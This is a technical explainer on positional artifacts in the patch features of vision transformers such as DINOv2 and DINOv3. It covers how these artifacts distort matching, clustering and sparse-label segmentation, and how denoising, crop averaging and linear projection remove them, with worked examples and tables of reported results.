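Positional artifacts do the most harm when a method compares patch features directly or learns from only a few labels. They give patches at the same position in two images similar features, even if the patches show different things. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled photographs can learn to ignore the artifacts. Standard benchmarks mostly test such classifiers, so they reveal little of the harm.

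### A worked example

Suppose a patch feature has three numbers. The first increases linearly from −3 at the left edge of the image to 3 at the right edge. The second is 1 if the patch shows a dog, and the third is 1 if it shows grass.

| Patch | Feature | Similarity to the dog on the right | Similarity without the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on the right | (3, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Grass on the right | (3, 0, 1) | 0.9 | 0 |
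| Dog on the left | (−3, 1, 0) | −0.8 | 1 |
| Grass on the left | (−3, 0, 1) | −0.9 | 0 |

All four vectors have length √10, so each cosine similarity is the dot product divided by 10. The two patches on the right have the same location but different content, and their similarity is (9 + 0 + 0)/10 = 0.9. The two dogs are in different locations, and their similarity is (−9 + 1 + 0)/10 = −0.8.

**Matching.** If one photograph has a dog on the right and another has a dog on the left and grass on the right, the first dog's nearest neighbour is the grass. This also happens with a much weaker ramp. If the ramp runs from −*a* to *a*, the grass scores *a*²/(*a*² + 1) and the second dog scores (1 − *a*²)/(1 + *a*²). The grass scores higher once *a*² exceeds 1/2, which is when position makes up more than a third of the feature's squared length. With the original ramp, a shift of only a third of the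 image width is enough. If the first dog is at 3 and the second is at 1, the second dog scores 0.894, just below the grass at 0.9.

Plain areas are even more likely to attract false matches. A faint patch of grass on the right, (3, 0, 0.1), has a similarity of 0.95 to the dog because its feature vector contains little except position. Cuttano and colleagues likewise found that false matches in DINOv3 typically fell on plain background.

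K-means tries to minimize the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. Grouping the four patches into left and right puts each at a squared distance of 0.5 from its centre, for a total of 2. Grouping them into dogs and grass makes each squared distance 9, for a total of 36. K-means therefore returns the two halves of the image.

**A classifier with few labels.** Suppose a user labels the dog on the right and the grass on the left. A linear classifier with its boundary midway between them gives a feature **f** the score (6, 1, −1) · **f**, where a positive score means "dog". It classifies both labelled patches correctly, with scores of 19 and −19. But it misclassifies the grass on the right, which scores 17, and the dog on the left, which scores −17, because it mainly separates right from left. If the user labels all four patches, the ramp no longer helps separate the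 classes. The boundary with the widest margin then has the weights (0, 1, −1), which ignore position.

### Matching across images

In *Lens*, Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2026) measured how often position decides a match in real features. Their program searches satellite images by comparing the DINOv3 features of an example the user clicks on, such as an irrigated field, with those of every other patch in the area.

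In a test on 300 pairs of image tiles, each patch was paired with its best match in the other tile. A tile has 256 patches, so a match should fall at the same grid position 0.39% of the time by chance. The measured rate was 5.2%, about 13 times as high. Removing the positional directions from the features lowered it to 0.8%.

Satellite tiles suit this test because their edges have nothing to do with what is on the ground. In ordinary photographs, some matches at the same position would be correct. The test counts only matches at exactly the same position, so it misses any that positional information shifted to a neighbouring patch.

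The bias also made the search less accurate. Removing the positional directions from the features raised the average F1 score across eight types of land cover from 0.276 to 0.349, and the score rose for every type. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of returned pixels that are correct with the share of correct pixels that are returned.

The patterns had little effect on searches for similar whole tiles. The program represents each tile by a single vector, and removing the positional directions changed the median similarity between tiles by at most 0.012. The positional part of these vectors is almost the same in every tile, so it does not favour one tile over another.

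Position information can help group patches within one image, because neighbouring patches often belong to the same object. Cuttano and colleagues therefore use the original DINOv3 features to divide an image into regions, and remove position information only when they compare two images. Removing it improves keypoint matching considerably for DINOv3 but hardly at all for DINOv2.

A linear probe still predicts position quite accurately from DINOv2 features, but it can amplify weak channels, which cosine similarity cannot do. DINOv2's position ramps can therefore be easy to detect with a probe and still be too small to change many matches.

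### Clustering photographs

Yu and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence on clustering, from a comparison of ten models. Eight were self-supervised: MAE, iBOT, DINO, DINOv2 with and without registers, DINOv3, MoCo v3 and Mugs. MoCo v3 and Mugs learn from whole views of an image, much as DINO does. The remaining models were CLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels.

For each layer and feature type, k-means grouped COCO-Stuff patches into 27 clusters. An algorithm then paired the clusters one-to-one with the dataset's 27 categories, choosing the pairing that agreed best with the human labels. The mIoU of the result measures how well the clusters follow content. The method has no trained classifier that could learn to ignore position.

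They measured the positional effect by the normalised mutual information between location and cluster. In their main comparison of keys from the Base models, every model scored higher than the human labels. In MAE, for example, the keys in the bottom-left corner fell into the same cluster across many images.

#### Keys and tokens

The positional effect is strongest in the keys and queries of models trained to predict hidden patches, and these features also had notably low mIoU. Tokens, which become the patch features most people use, gave the best segmentation in every model except MAE-Large.

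Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in keypoint matching, the task of finding the same point, such as an ear, on another object of the same kind. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for Base models, using the best layer for each type of feature.

| Model | Predicts hidden patches in training | Keys | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | No | 31.9 | 34.2 |
| Mugs | No | 36.6 | 38.6 |
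| DINO | No | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| iBOT | Yes | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| DINOv2 | Yes | 44.6 | 57.3 |
| DINOv3 | Yes | 39.2 | 57.9 |
| MAE | Yes | 26.6 | 19.5 |

Keys are almost as good as tokens in the three models that do not predict hidden patches, but 9 to 19 points worse in iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3. MAE is an exception, since its tokens do even worse than its keys. Keys and tokens differ in more than position, so the table does not prove that position causes the gap, but the gap is largest in the models whose keys are most positional.

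The use of keys as descriptors goes back to early work on DINO. In *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors*, Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) found that shallow features mostly encode position and that deeper ones encode more content. They also found more positional bias in the keys and queries of the middle layers than in the values and tokens, but still recommended keys because they gave cleaner similarity maps in DINO. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that this advice does not carry over to models trained with hidden patches.

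#### "Ceiling" and "floor" in DINOv3-Large

The tokens of DINOv3-Large form the false "ceiling" and "floor" clusters along the top and bottom of images, and a false "solid" cluster in some strips along the sides. The clusters probably get these names because the pairing step must give every cluster a category, and real ceilings and floors are the categories that overlap best with the top and bottom of a photograph.

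Such clusters harm more than the pixels in the strips. There are only 27 clusters, so each one that a border strip takes up is unavailable for a real category, and that category's score falls too.

The Base version of DINOv3 has a weaker positional effect than Large, confined to the lower edge, and a higher mIoU. Yu and colleagues suggest that the stronger positional effect is a key reason why the larger model does worse. *Training-free Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation via Robust Semantic Representation and Matching* (2026) reports a similar reversal, in which DINOv3-Small outperformed DINOv3-Base at segmentation from a few examples and position-sensitive channels had less influence on Small's final output. Two models are too few to establish a link between position sensitivity and segmentation performance.

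Positional clusters also appear in other models. In iBOT, a segment labelled as a vehicle keeps appearing in the lower centre of images that have no vehicle there. DINOv2-Large has clusters tied to fixed regions, much like DINOv3-Large.

In DINOv2-Large with registers, the positional effect is much weaker, although the clusters are noisier and more fragmented. This is surprising because Darcet and colleagues found that position is about as easy to read from normal patches with registers as without them. Registers may weaken the effect by removing high-norm tokens, which point in nearly the same direction and are more common at some grid positions, so they could form clusters tied to location. However, these tokens make up only a small share of patches, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

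#### Does position cause the low scores?

Features with a stronger positional effect tended to give worse segmentation, with a correlation of −0.59 between positional effect and mIoU across all models, layers and feature types. Yu and colleagues argue that part of this link is causal by definition, because a perfect segmentation would have exactly the positional effect of the human labels, so any excess implies some error. But many errors have nothing to do with position. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the possible causes of DINOv3-Large's poor result.

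One of these is a mismatch between the clusters and the labeled categories. For example, the larger iBOT groups heads, arms and legs across people and animals more consistently than the smaller one. That is arguably a better understanding of the images, but it lowers mIoU if the labels only distinguish whole people from whole animals. It could also raise the measured positional effect, because heads tend to be higher in a photograph than legs. A model could therefore score badly on both measures without any positional artifact.

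The correlation also treats the layers of one network as separate data points, although neighbouring layers are very similar. The reported significance (*p* < 0.001) therefore overstates how much independent evidence there is.

Keypoint matching, by contrast, improves with model size. DINOv3-Large gets 60.3% of matches right with its tokens, compared with 57.9% for Base, and the larger version also does better for the other models with two sizes. A strong border effect may matter less in matching because keypoints lie on objects, and few objects are confined to the edge of the image.

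### Few labels on microscope images

Materials scientists often segment a micrograph by marking a few pixels of each class and training a small classifier to label the rest. This is close to the worst case in the worked example, because there are few labels and the same material can appear anywhere in the image.

Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper (2024), in *Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation*, found that a classifier can fit to position in DINOv2 features when the labels are unevenly spread. Averaging the features over flipped copies of the image reduced the problem but left a bias towards the centre. Flipping reverses a left-to-right ramp, so averaging cancels it, but a pattern that is symmetric about the centre is unchanged by the flip and remains.

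Pawlowsky and colleagues tested this kind of segmentation on a natural photograph and on electron micrographs of two battery electrodes. They compared DINOv2, DINOv2 with the denoiser of Yang and colleagues, DINOv3, and their own less positional versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which they had retrained with ALiBi. The procedure was the same for each:

1. Extract the patch features, rescale them and reduce them to nine channels with PCA.
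2. Enlarge them to the size of the image and add standard measurements of each pixel's surroundings, such as blurs and edges.
3. Train a classifier made of decision trees on the few labelled pixels.
4. Apply it to every pixel and smooth the result.

The labels, standard measurements and classifier settings were identical, so only the patch features differed. On the natural photograph, the results were similar. On the micrographs, the classifiers using DINOv2 features, with or without the denoiser, failed to predict some classes in the centre or at the bottom of the image. The features with less positional information gave much more even results.

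Step 1 may make the problem worse. The nine channels are likely to include the ramps, which stand out most in uniform micrographs. A decision tree can then separate two labelled regions with a single threshold on one channel. The denoiser gave little protection because it removes only part of the ramps, lowering the ramp score on micrographs from 0.86 to 0.80.

Pawlowsky and colleagues call their labels "in a sense, adversarial" because the labels are very sparse and spread across the image. They say that more labels, placed closer together, can improve the results for the other features. Their examples therefore show how the failure happens but don't establish how often it does.

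In a second test, classifiers were trained on five micrographs of nickel alloys and tested on 17 others. Each round added 15 short scribbles, one per class on every training image. An algorithm generated the scribbles from the correct labels. The table gives mIoU on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Features | At the start | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 29 | 69 |
| Less positional DINOv2 | 57 | 75 |

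The gap shrinks from 28 points to 6, as one would expect if the classifier learns from extra labels to ignore position. Denoised DINOv2 did slightly worse than the original. The two models in the table also differ in their retraining, so position may not account for the whole gap.

Features with less positional information do not always give better segmentations. Pawlowsky and colleagues repeated the sparse-label test with a wider range of models and compared the results with segmentations made from many more labels. When the classifier had only the patch features, self-supervised models such as DINOv2 beat models trained on labels or captions, despite being far more positional, because their richer content mattered more. When the classifier also had the blurs and edges, the less positional models did better. The retrained DINOv2 came first in both cases.

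The same bias affects systems that use feature differences to select image regions. *AutoRASOR* (Zhang, Taha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that operates an electron microscope and zooms in on the patches whose DINOv3 features differ most from each other. With strongly positional features, this rule would favour patches on opposite sides of the image over patches of different materials. In the worked example, the patch least similar to the dog on the right is the grass on the left, and the grass beside the dog would be chosen last. Zhang and colleagues take their features from layer 5 to limit this bias, because they consider the later layers more positional.

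### Why standard benchmarks hide the harm

The usual benchmark trains a linear probe on a large set of labelled photographs. Splitting a feature into the overall mean **μ**, the positional component **pos**_p and the content residual **c** shows how the probe can avoid the bias. Its score for category *k* is

$$\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{f} + b_k = (\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + b_k) + \mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{pos}_p + \mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

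If the weights **w**_k are orthogonal to the positional directions, the middle term is zero everywhere. The probe loses little from this constraint, because position occupies only a few of the hundreds of directions in the last layers.

A probe trained on a benchmark has plenty of data from which to learn weights that ignore position. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained probes on about 1,400 VOC12 images per pass through the data, each with 1,369 patches. Most categories appear in many places across those 1.9 million patches. A user who draws 15 scribbles gives the classifier far less evidence that position is irrelevant.

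They checked whether the probe had learned to ignore position by shifting the test images, wrapping whatever left one side around to the other. The content moves but the positional pattern stays in place, so a probe that relied on location should do worse. For DINOv2, mIoU fell only from 76.2 to 76.0. Turning the images upside down lowered it to 47.6, but the less positional model fell almost as far, to 49.9, so most of that drop must come from the unfamiliar orientation.

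On the unshifted images, the less positional model scored 76.9, 0.7 points above DINOv2. Its lead was 28 points at the start of the microscopy test.

Using position can also help a model on photographs, because training and test images share regularities such as sky at the top. A classifier that leans towards "sky" for high patches will often be right. Cuttano and colleagues point out that absolute position can help to predict sky but makes matching between images harder. A benchmark score combines this benefit with any harm, so neither can be measured from the score alone.

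Even matching can benefit from position if objects tend to have similar layouts. Points along an animal's tail have much the same content, so Amir and colleagues deliberately chose features from a middle layer, which also encode where a point lies. On 360 pairs of photographs, matching with DINO's keys found 52.3% of the corresponding points using layer 9 and 47.1% using layer 11. The two layers differ in other ways too, so position may explain only part of the gain.

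Medical images provide a clearer case, because the lungs are in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray. *FoRIS* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) segments an object from one marked example using DINOv3 features. Removing position from every image gave an mIoU of 84.9 on chest X-rays, while keeping it for pairs of images that were already very similar gave 87.6. On COCO photographs, where layouts vary much more, the two rules gave the same score.

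The effect of the selective removal step on skin-lesion scores depends on the rest of the method. Adding the step to a basic version lowered the skin-lesion score from 46.8 to 41.2, although it raised the COCO score from 43.7 to 46.9. In the complete system, the same step raised the skin-lesion score from 59.2 to 62.9.

Hu and colleagues also tried adding each patch's coordinates to the features before clustering. This raised the score on chest X-rays from 86.7 to 87.8 but lowered it on underwater photographs from 59.0 to 58.8.

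## How can the semantic and positional parts of one image's features be separated?

One can separate the semantic and positional parts by running the network on many crops of the same image. An object's position on the patch grid changes from crop to crop, while a positional artifact stays in place. Denoising Vision Transformers (DVT), a method by Yang and colleagues, uses this difference. DVT removes much of the visible texture from DINOv2's features, and it improves segmentation by one to two points on average across six networks. It removes much less of the ramps, and a large part of the improvement comes from averaging over crops.

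### Why crops of one image are enough

Yang and colleagues write the network's output as a sum of three terms:

$$\text{output} \approx f(\text{image}) + g(\text{position}) + h(\text{image}, \text{position})$$

The term *f* depends only on the image, *g* depends only on a patch's place in the grid, and *h* depends on both. An artifact that is stronger on plain sky than on fur, for example, would belong to *h*. *EmerNeRF* (2023), a method for reconstructing moving scenes in 3D, had already used a version without *h*, modelling DINOv2's features as clean features plus one learned artifact map shared by all images.

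Averaging features over thousands of images, as Doshi and colleagues do, also isolates a positional component. But each image then supplies only one feature per location, so the same content is never compared at two positions, as it can be with crops of one image.

Suppose a photograph is a strip of three pieces, A, B and C, whose correct values in one feature channel are 5, 1 and 3. The network processes two pieces at a time, and its artifact adds 1 to the value at the left position and subtracts 1 from the value at the right.

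| Crop | Output at the left position | Output at the right position |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| B and C | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The crop of A and B alone does not reveal the artifact, because content values of 6 and 0 with no artifact would give the same outputs. B's output is 0 when it is on the right of one crop and 2 when it is on the left of the other. Its content is the same in both, so the left position must add 2 more than the right. Splitting this difference evenly gives an artifact of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and subtracting it from the outputs recovers the content values 5, 1 and 3. The same reasoning works for any number of crops, as long as their overlaps link all the grid positions.

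Crops cannot determine *f* and *g* exactly, because adding a constant, such as 10, to every value of *f* and subtracting it from every value of *g* leaves all the outputs unchanged. This is harmless within one image because every patch shifts by the same amount.

The example also assumes that B's features stay the same when its surroundings change. Yang and colleagues start from the principle that an object's features should not depend on the viewing window, its size or its orientation. Real networks follow this only roughly. A dog's ear that fills a crop gets slightly different features from an ear on a whole dog, so the fit can recover only a compromise between the views.

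### Fitting the model to one image

DVT fits the model from scratch for every image. It takes 768 random crops, each covering between a tenth and a half of the image, flips about half of them, and resizes them all to 518 by 518 pixels. The frozen network turns each crop into a 37 by 37 grid of features, which gives about a million feature vectors for the model to fit.

The *semantics field* 𝓕 is a small network that represents *f*. It takes a point in the original photograph, looks it up in 16 grids of learned numbers, with 16 to 1,024 cells along each side, and passes the results through two layers to produce a feature vector. Because it accepts any coordinate, the patches of different crops do not have to line up.

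The *artifact field* 𝓖 represents *g*. It is a table with one learned vector for each of the 1,369 grid positions, and all crops of an image share it. For each patch of a crop, the model adds the value of 𝓕 at the patch's place in the photograph to the value of 𝓖 at its place in the grid.

The *residual predictor*, a three-layer network, represents *h*. It takes the raw feature of a single patch and predicts the error in the sum of the two fields.

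Let **y** be the raw feature of a patch, **ŷ**′ the sum of the two fields, and Δ̂ the predicted residual. Training runs for 20,000 steps, each on 2,048 randomly chosen features. For the first half, DVT leaves out the residual and adjusts both fields to minimise

$$1 - \cos(\mathbf{y}, \hat{\mathbf{y}}') + \|\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}'\|_2$$

The first part penalises a wrong direction, and the last part penalises any distance from the raw feature. For the second half, DVT freezes the artifact field and trains the semantics field together with the residual predictor:

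$$1 - \cos(\mathbf{y}, \hat{\mathbf{y}}) + \|\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}\|_2 + 0.1\,\|\text{sg}(\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}') - \hat{\Delta}\|_2 + 0.02\,\|\hat{\Delta}\|_1, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = \hat{\mathbf{y}}' + \text{sg}(\hat{\Delta})$$

The stop-gradient operation sg treats its argument as a constant when gradients are computed. The direction and distance terms therefore adjust only the semantics field, and the two remaining terms adjust only the residual predictor. The last term keeps the residual small.

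These precautions matter because the residual predictor receives the raw feature as input. If it trained from the start without a penalty, it could copy that feature to its output, leaving nothing for the fields to fit. By the time its training starts, the fields already account for most of the raw feature.

After training, DVT keeps the semantics field as the clean version of the image's features and discards the rest. Fitting one image takes about 100 to 160 seconds, including extracting the features of all the crops.

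### A denoiser that needs one pass

That is too slow for most uses. Yang and colleagues also found that features cleaned one image at a time can shift relative to each other, which makes them harder to compare between images. They attribute this to sample bias. The shift may also come from the undetermined constant, because each image has its own artifact field and could end up with a different constant.

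They therefore clean 10,000 images from the VOC2007 and VOC2012 datasets with the slow method and train a second network, the denoiser, to predict the clean features from the raw ones. The denoiser is a single transformer block with its own learned position embeddings. It has 8% as many weights as the Base network it follows and trains in about two hours on eight GPUs. It can then clean the features of a new image in one pass.

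Cleaning the 10,000 images one at a time would take 280 to 440 hours, but the fits are independent, so many can run at once. The denoiser still improves results when trained on only 100 to 1,000 images. It works only on the layer it was trained on, so getting clean features from several layers requires a denoiser for each.

Yang and colleagues compared several designs for the denoiser by training a linear probe on its output and measuring segmentation on VOC2012.

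| Denoiser | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None (raw DINOv2) | 83.60 |
| Three layers that treat each patch separately | 82.15 |
| Three layers that see a patch's immediate neighbours | 83.27 |
| Transformer block | 84.81 |
| Transformer block with position embeddings | 84.84 |

The new position embeddings barely change the score. One likely reason is that the block can already get each patch's location from the raw features. Yang and colleagues kept the embeddings because the feature maps looked better with them.

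The poor results of the simpler designs suggest that cleaning a patch requires information from patches further away. Another possible explanation is that a transformer block adds a correction to its input, whereas the other designs, as described, have to rebuild the whole feature and can lose information.

### How much position is left?

Yang and colleagues compared the raw features with the two fields using the maximal information coefficient, their score from 0 to 1 for how strongly features depend on position. For one channel *X* and one coordinate *Y*, it is

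$$\text{MIC}(X;Y) = \max_{|X||Y| < B} \frac{I[X;Y]}{\log_2 \min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

Here |*X*| and |*Y*| are the numbers of bins, *I* is the mutual information between the binned values, and *B* limits the number of cells, |*X*||*Y*|. The paper sets *B* to the number of patches raised to the power 0.6, which allows about 76 cells for 1,369 patches.

| Features | CLIP | DeiT-III | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
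| Raw features | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Semantics field | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Artifact field | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

In DINOv2 and DeiT-III, the semantics field depends on position much less than the raw features do, while the artifact field depends on it about as much as the raw features or more. In CLIP, there was little position dependence to remove by this measure. The remaining 0.22 for DINOv2 may come partly from the layouts of the photographs themselves.

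Denoising does much less well on the ramp probe of Pawlowsky and colleagues. On micrographs, where layout cannot explain the score, DINOv2-S fell only from 0.86 to 0.80 after denoising, which means the probe's typical error rose from about 11% to about 13% of the image's width. The score fell from 0.89 to 0.83 on white noise and from 0.70 to 0.68 on textures.

The maximal information coefficient uses only the single best channel, whereas a linear probe combines all channels. If denoising merely halves the strength of a ramp everywhere, doubling the probe's weights compensates. The probe's score falls only if other variation in the features now obscures the ramp.

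Yang and colleagues measured the semantics field, which DVT fits to each image, whereas Pawlowsky and colleagues measured the output of the one-pass denoiser. The denoiser was trained on ordinary photographs, which are very different from micrographs and noise. Running the ramp probe on semantics fields fitted to micrographs would show whether the problem lies in the separation itself or only in the denoiser.

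Pawlowsky and colleagues also found that denoising reduces the left-to-right bias but makes the top-to-bottom bias more prominent. In their segmentations of microscope images, the errors made with denoised features followed the same vertical pattern.

The way DVT crops images may explain this. No crop extends beyond the photograph, so a point at the photograph's top edge can only appear at the top edge of a crop. A point at the left edge is limited in the same way, but flipping the crop horizontally moves it to the right edge. If DVT's random flips are all horizontal, as is usual in image processing, they never move points near the top or bottom to the opposite edge. Adding vertical flips would be a simple test of this explanation.

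### Results on segmentation and depth

Yang and colleagues tested the denoiser in 2024 on Base versions of six networks. They trained linear probes on both the original and the denoised features. For depth, the table gives the percentage of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| Network | VOC2012, mIoU | ADE20K, mIoU | Depth, % of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
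| DINO | 63.00 → 66.22 | 31.03 → 32.40 | 73.19 → 73.53 |
| DeiT-III | 70.62 → 73.36 | 32.73 → 36.57 | 72.16 → 71.36 |
| EVA-02 | 71.52 → 73.15 | 37.45 → 37.87 | 63.68 → 68.52 |
| CLIP | 77.78 → 79.01 | 40.51 → 41.10 | 73.95 → 74.61 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 83.64 → 84.50 | 48.22 → 49.34 | 87.88 → 88.26 |
| DINOv2 | 83.60 → 84.84 | 47.29 → 48.66 | 86.88 → 87.58 |

Segmentation improves for every network on both datasets. The denoiser was trained only on VOC images, so the gains on ADE20K show that it generalises to other photographs. Depth results are mixed. DeiT-III gets worse, and DINO improves slightly by this measure but has a larger average relative error (0.1731, up from 0.1701).

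Some of the gain probably has little to do with removing the visible texture. DINO improves more on VOC2012 than any other network, although Yang and colleagues saw very few artifacts in its features. DINO does have ramps, but a probe with this many labels can learn to ignore them. The semantics field might contain finer detail than the raw features, because the crops enlarge the photograph and each patch covers a smaller part of it. A denoiser trained on this field could learn to add some of that detail.

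Yang and colleagues point out that the denoised Base model beats the published VOC2012 score of DINOv2-giant, a network 13 times as large, which is 83.0. But the raw Base model already beats that score in their own test, with 83.60. The two sets of numbers evidently come from different test conditions, so comparing them does little to show how much denoising helps.

#### An independent test

Chen and colleagues repeated the linear-probe test with DVT on other versions of CLIP. One of these, DFN-CLIP, learned from more carefully filtered data.

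| Network | VOC, mIoU | ADE20K, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.13 → 85.43 | 47.82 → 48.86 |
| CLIP | 73.88 → 74.74 | 35.78 → 36.39 |
| OpenCLIP | 71.31 → 71.03 | 37.68 → 36.69 |
| DFN-CLIP | 71.98 → 70.47 | 36.81 → 35.77 |

The gains on DINOv2 are robust, and depth estimation also improved on every measure. On OpenCLIP and DFN-CLIP, denoising made segmentation worse on both datasets.

Chen and colleagues also tested DVT on two methods that use CLIP to segment images from text descriptions, with no trained classifier. DVT lowered MaskCLIP's average score over eight benchmarks from 32.21 to 30.96 and raised NACLIP's from 39.41 to 39.91.

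Their explanation is that CLIP's artifacts, unlike DINOv2's, are not fixed to the grid. The artifact field has one vector per grid position, so it cannot represent a pattern that moves from crop to crop. The residual predictor could in principle, but the penalty keeps its output small.

### Averaging gives nearly half the gain

Fitting the semantics field without an artifact field amounts to averaging the features of many crops. Yang and colleagues tested this version to measure how much the rest of the model contributes. They averaged the features within each labelled region of the VOC2012 training images, then classified every validation pixel by its 20 nearest neighbours among these averages.

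| Model fitted to each image | mIoU | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw DINOv2) | 65.35 | |
| Semantics field only | 67.81 | 2.46 |
| With the artifact field | 70.82 | 3.01 |
| With the artifact field and the residual | 70.94 | 0.12 |

Averaging accounts for 2.46 of the 5.59 points gained, or 44%. Only the 3.01 points from the artifact field are clearly due to modelling position. Averaging many views of an object also evens out errors unrelated to position, so not all of its gain comes from removing artifacts.

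The residual adds almost nothing, but this doesn't show that position and content hardly interact in DINOv2, because DVT is designed to keep the residual small and adds it only after the fields have explained most of the output.

The total gain here is more than four times the 1.24 points that the linear probe gained on the same dataset. One reason is that the nearest-neighbour test compares features directly, so it is more sensitive to positional artifacts. The tests also used different features, with the linear probe on the denoiser's output and the nearest-neighbour test on features cleaned image by image.

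In the strip of A, B and C, averaging removes the artifact only from B. B appears once on each side, so the artifact cancels and B's average is 1, the correct value. A appears only on the left and C only on the right, so their averages are 6 and 2 instead of 5 and 3. Averaging cleans the middle of a photograph better than its edges, and an explicit artifact field corrects both.

Averaging is much cheaper, however. Chen and colleagues use ten views of each image, one of them unchanged and the others shifted by up to 15% of the image's length, with random left-right flips. They move the features back into place and take the mean, all in less than 200 milliseconds. They also prove that the mean is the best answer by one common standard. If **f**₁ to **f**ₙ are the features of the same spot in *n* views, the sum of squared distances to a vector **f** is

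$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\mathbf{f}_i - \mathbf{f}\|^2 = n\,\Big\|\mathbf{f} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{f}_i\Big\|^2 + \text{a constant}$$

and is smallest when **f** is the mean. A grid of features fitted to the views by gradient descent on squared error would therefore end up at the same values, only more slowly.

The proof is about how well the mean fits the views and does not show that the mean is free of artifacts. Averaging over small shifts blurs the artifact, which removes texture that alternates from patch to patch. A ramp remains, because shifts in opposite directions cancel and leave its value at each spot unchanged. Flipping removes a left-to-right ramp but not a top-to-bottom one.

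Chen and colleagues use these averages as targets for retraining a copy of the network with added registers. For DINOv2, the retrained network scores slightly below DVT on VOC (84.85 against 85.43) and ADE20K (48.66 against 48.86), but does better on depth. It also does better than DVT on all the versions of CLIP. Averaging makes no assumption about where the artifacts lie, which may explain why it is more reliable on networks whose artifacts move.

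### Finding objects without labels

The most striking improvement in the 2024 results is in object discovery, where a program must draw a box around a main object in each image without training on labels. The score is the percentage of images in which the box has an intersection over union above 0.5 with a labelled box. On VOC2007, denoising raised DINOv2's score from 30.8 to 58.0, and that of DINOv2 with registers from 38.0 to 56.1.

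The program, called LOST, needs a signal for which patches are likely to belong to an object. Yang and colleagues used the length of the patch features, because they noticed that denoised features are longer on objects than on the background. Denoising was not designed to produce this difference, so the score reflects a change in feature length as well as any loss of positional information. A program that ignores length might gain less from denoising.

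Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*. They used TokenCut, which links patches by the cosine similarity of their last-layer keys and then cuts the resulting graph in two. DVT lowered the VOC2007 score of DINOv2-Base from 47.7 to 40.2 and that of Large from 46.4 to 44.1, but raised that of Small from 40.7 to 42.5.

This test may be unfair to DVT, because its denoiser learned to clean the network's output, not its keys. Lin and colleagues chose the keys so that they could compare every method under the same conditions. But the two results show that the 27-point gain depends on the program and the features it reads, so it does not mean that denoising makes objects easier to find in general.

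The *DVT* project page gives a more direct illustration, using principal components that Yang and colleagues computed over frames from many videos. In the original DINOv2, the top three components mainly showed positional patterns, and the object was most visible in the fifth. After denoising, the object was clearly visible in the second. Fel and colleagues found that position usually matches the third to fifth components of a photograph's features. They analysed one image at a time and used DINOv2 with registers, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

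### When a task needs position

Object detectors predict the coordinates of a box around each object, and position information helps them do this. When Yang and colleagues trained a detector on denoised features, it did no better than one trained on the original features. They suspected that denoising had removed information the detector needed, so they added a fixed sinusoidal position signal to the denoised features.

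With this signal, the denoised features gave an average precision of 79.9 over the six networks, compared with 79.2 for the original features. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the boxes are both correct and complete. Adding the same signal to the original features gave 79.0, so the signal helped only after denoising. This would be expected if the original features already contain the position information that a detector can use.

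Yang and colleagues give no score for denoised features without the added signal, so the size of the loss is unknown. The loss is also hard to reconcile with the ramp-probe results, in which position was almost as readable after denoising as before. Perhaps the denoiser removes the fine location information that box edges require but leaves the coarse ramps.

In *ElasticDino*, Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues (2026) also warn that removing position entirely makes it much harder to model how objects relate in space. Their network enlarges DINOv2's feature map and corrects its artifacts without editing any feature. At each location, a small network uses the image and the features to select a nearby point from which to copy the whole feature vector.

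One displacement can correct all channels at once because the channels tend to have artifacts in the same places. In plain areas of photographs, the strength of the change from patch to patch had a rank correlation of 0.29 between different channels of DINOv2, compared with 0.11 between the channels and the image.

Mizrahi and colleagues report that the visible artifacts shrink, but position remains in the features and is easier to recover than after other enlargement methods. This is because features are copied between patches. A stray patch on a plain wall can take its feature from a cleaner neighbour, which removes the blotch, but the positional signal changes gradually across the image, so the neighbour's is nearly the same.

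## Can position be removed by a linear projection?

A linear projection can remove much of the position information that disturbs comparisons between images. It deletes chosen directions from every patch feature, so the result depends on how well those directions match the ones that encode position. The gains reach several points when a method works from a single example, but are mostly below one point when it has thousands of labelled images. The projection also deletes any content along the same directions.

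### The operation

Let **z** be a patch feature with *D* numbers. Let *U* be a matrix whose *k* columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the positional subspace, meaning the few directions that encode location. The projection replaces **z** by

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{z} - UU^\top\mathbf{z}$$

The product *U*ᵀ**z** gives the feature's *k* coordinates inside the subspace. Multiplying by *U* turns them back into a *D*-dimensional vector, which the formula subtracts from **z**. The whole operation is one multiplication by the matrix *I* − *UU*ᵀ, which is the same for every patch of every image.

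In the earlier example of dogs and grass, the first of three numbers encodes position, so *U* is the single column (1, 0, 0)ᵀ. The projection changes the dog on the right from (3, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0), the grass beside it from (3, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 1), and the dog on the left from (−3, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0). The similarity between the dog on the right and the grass beside it falls from 0.9 to 0, and the similarity between the two dogs rises from −0.8 to 1.

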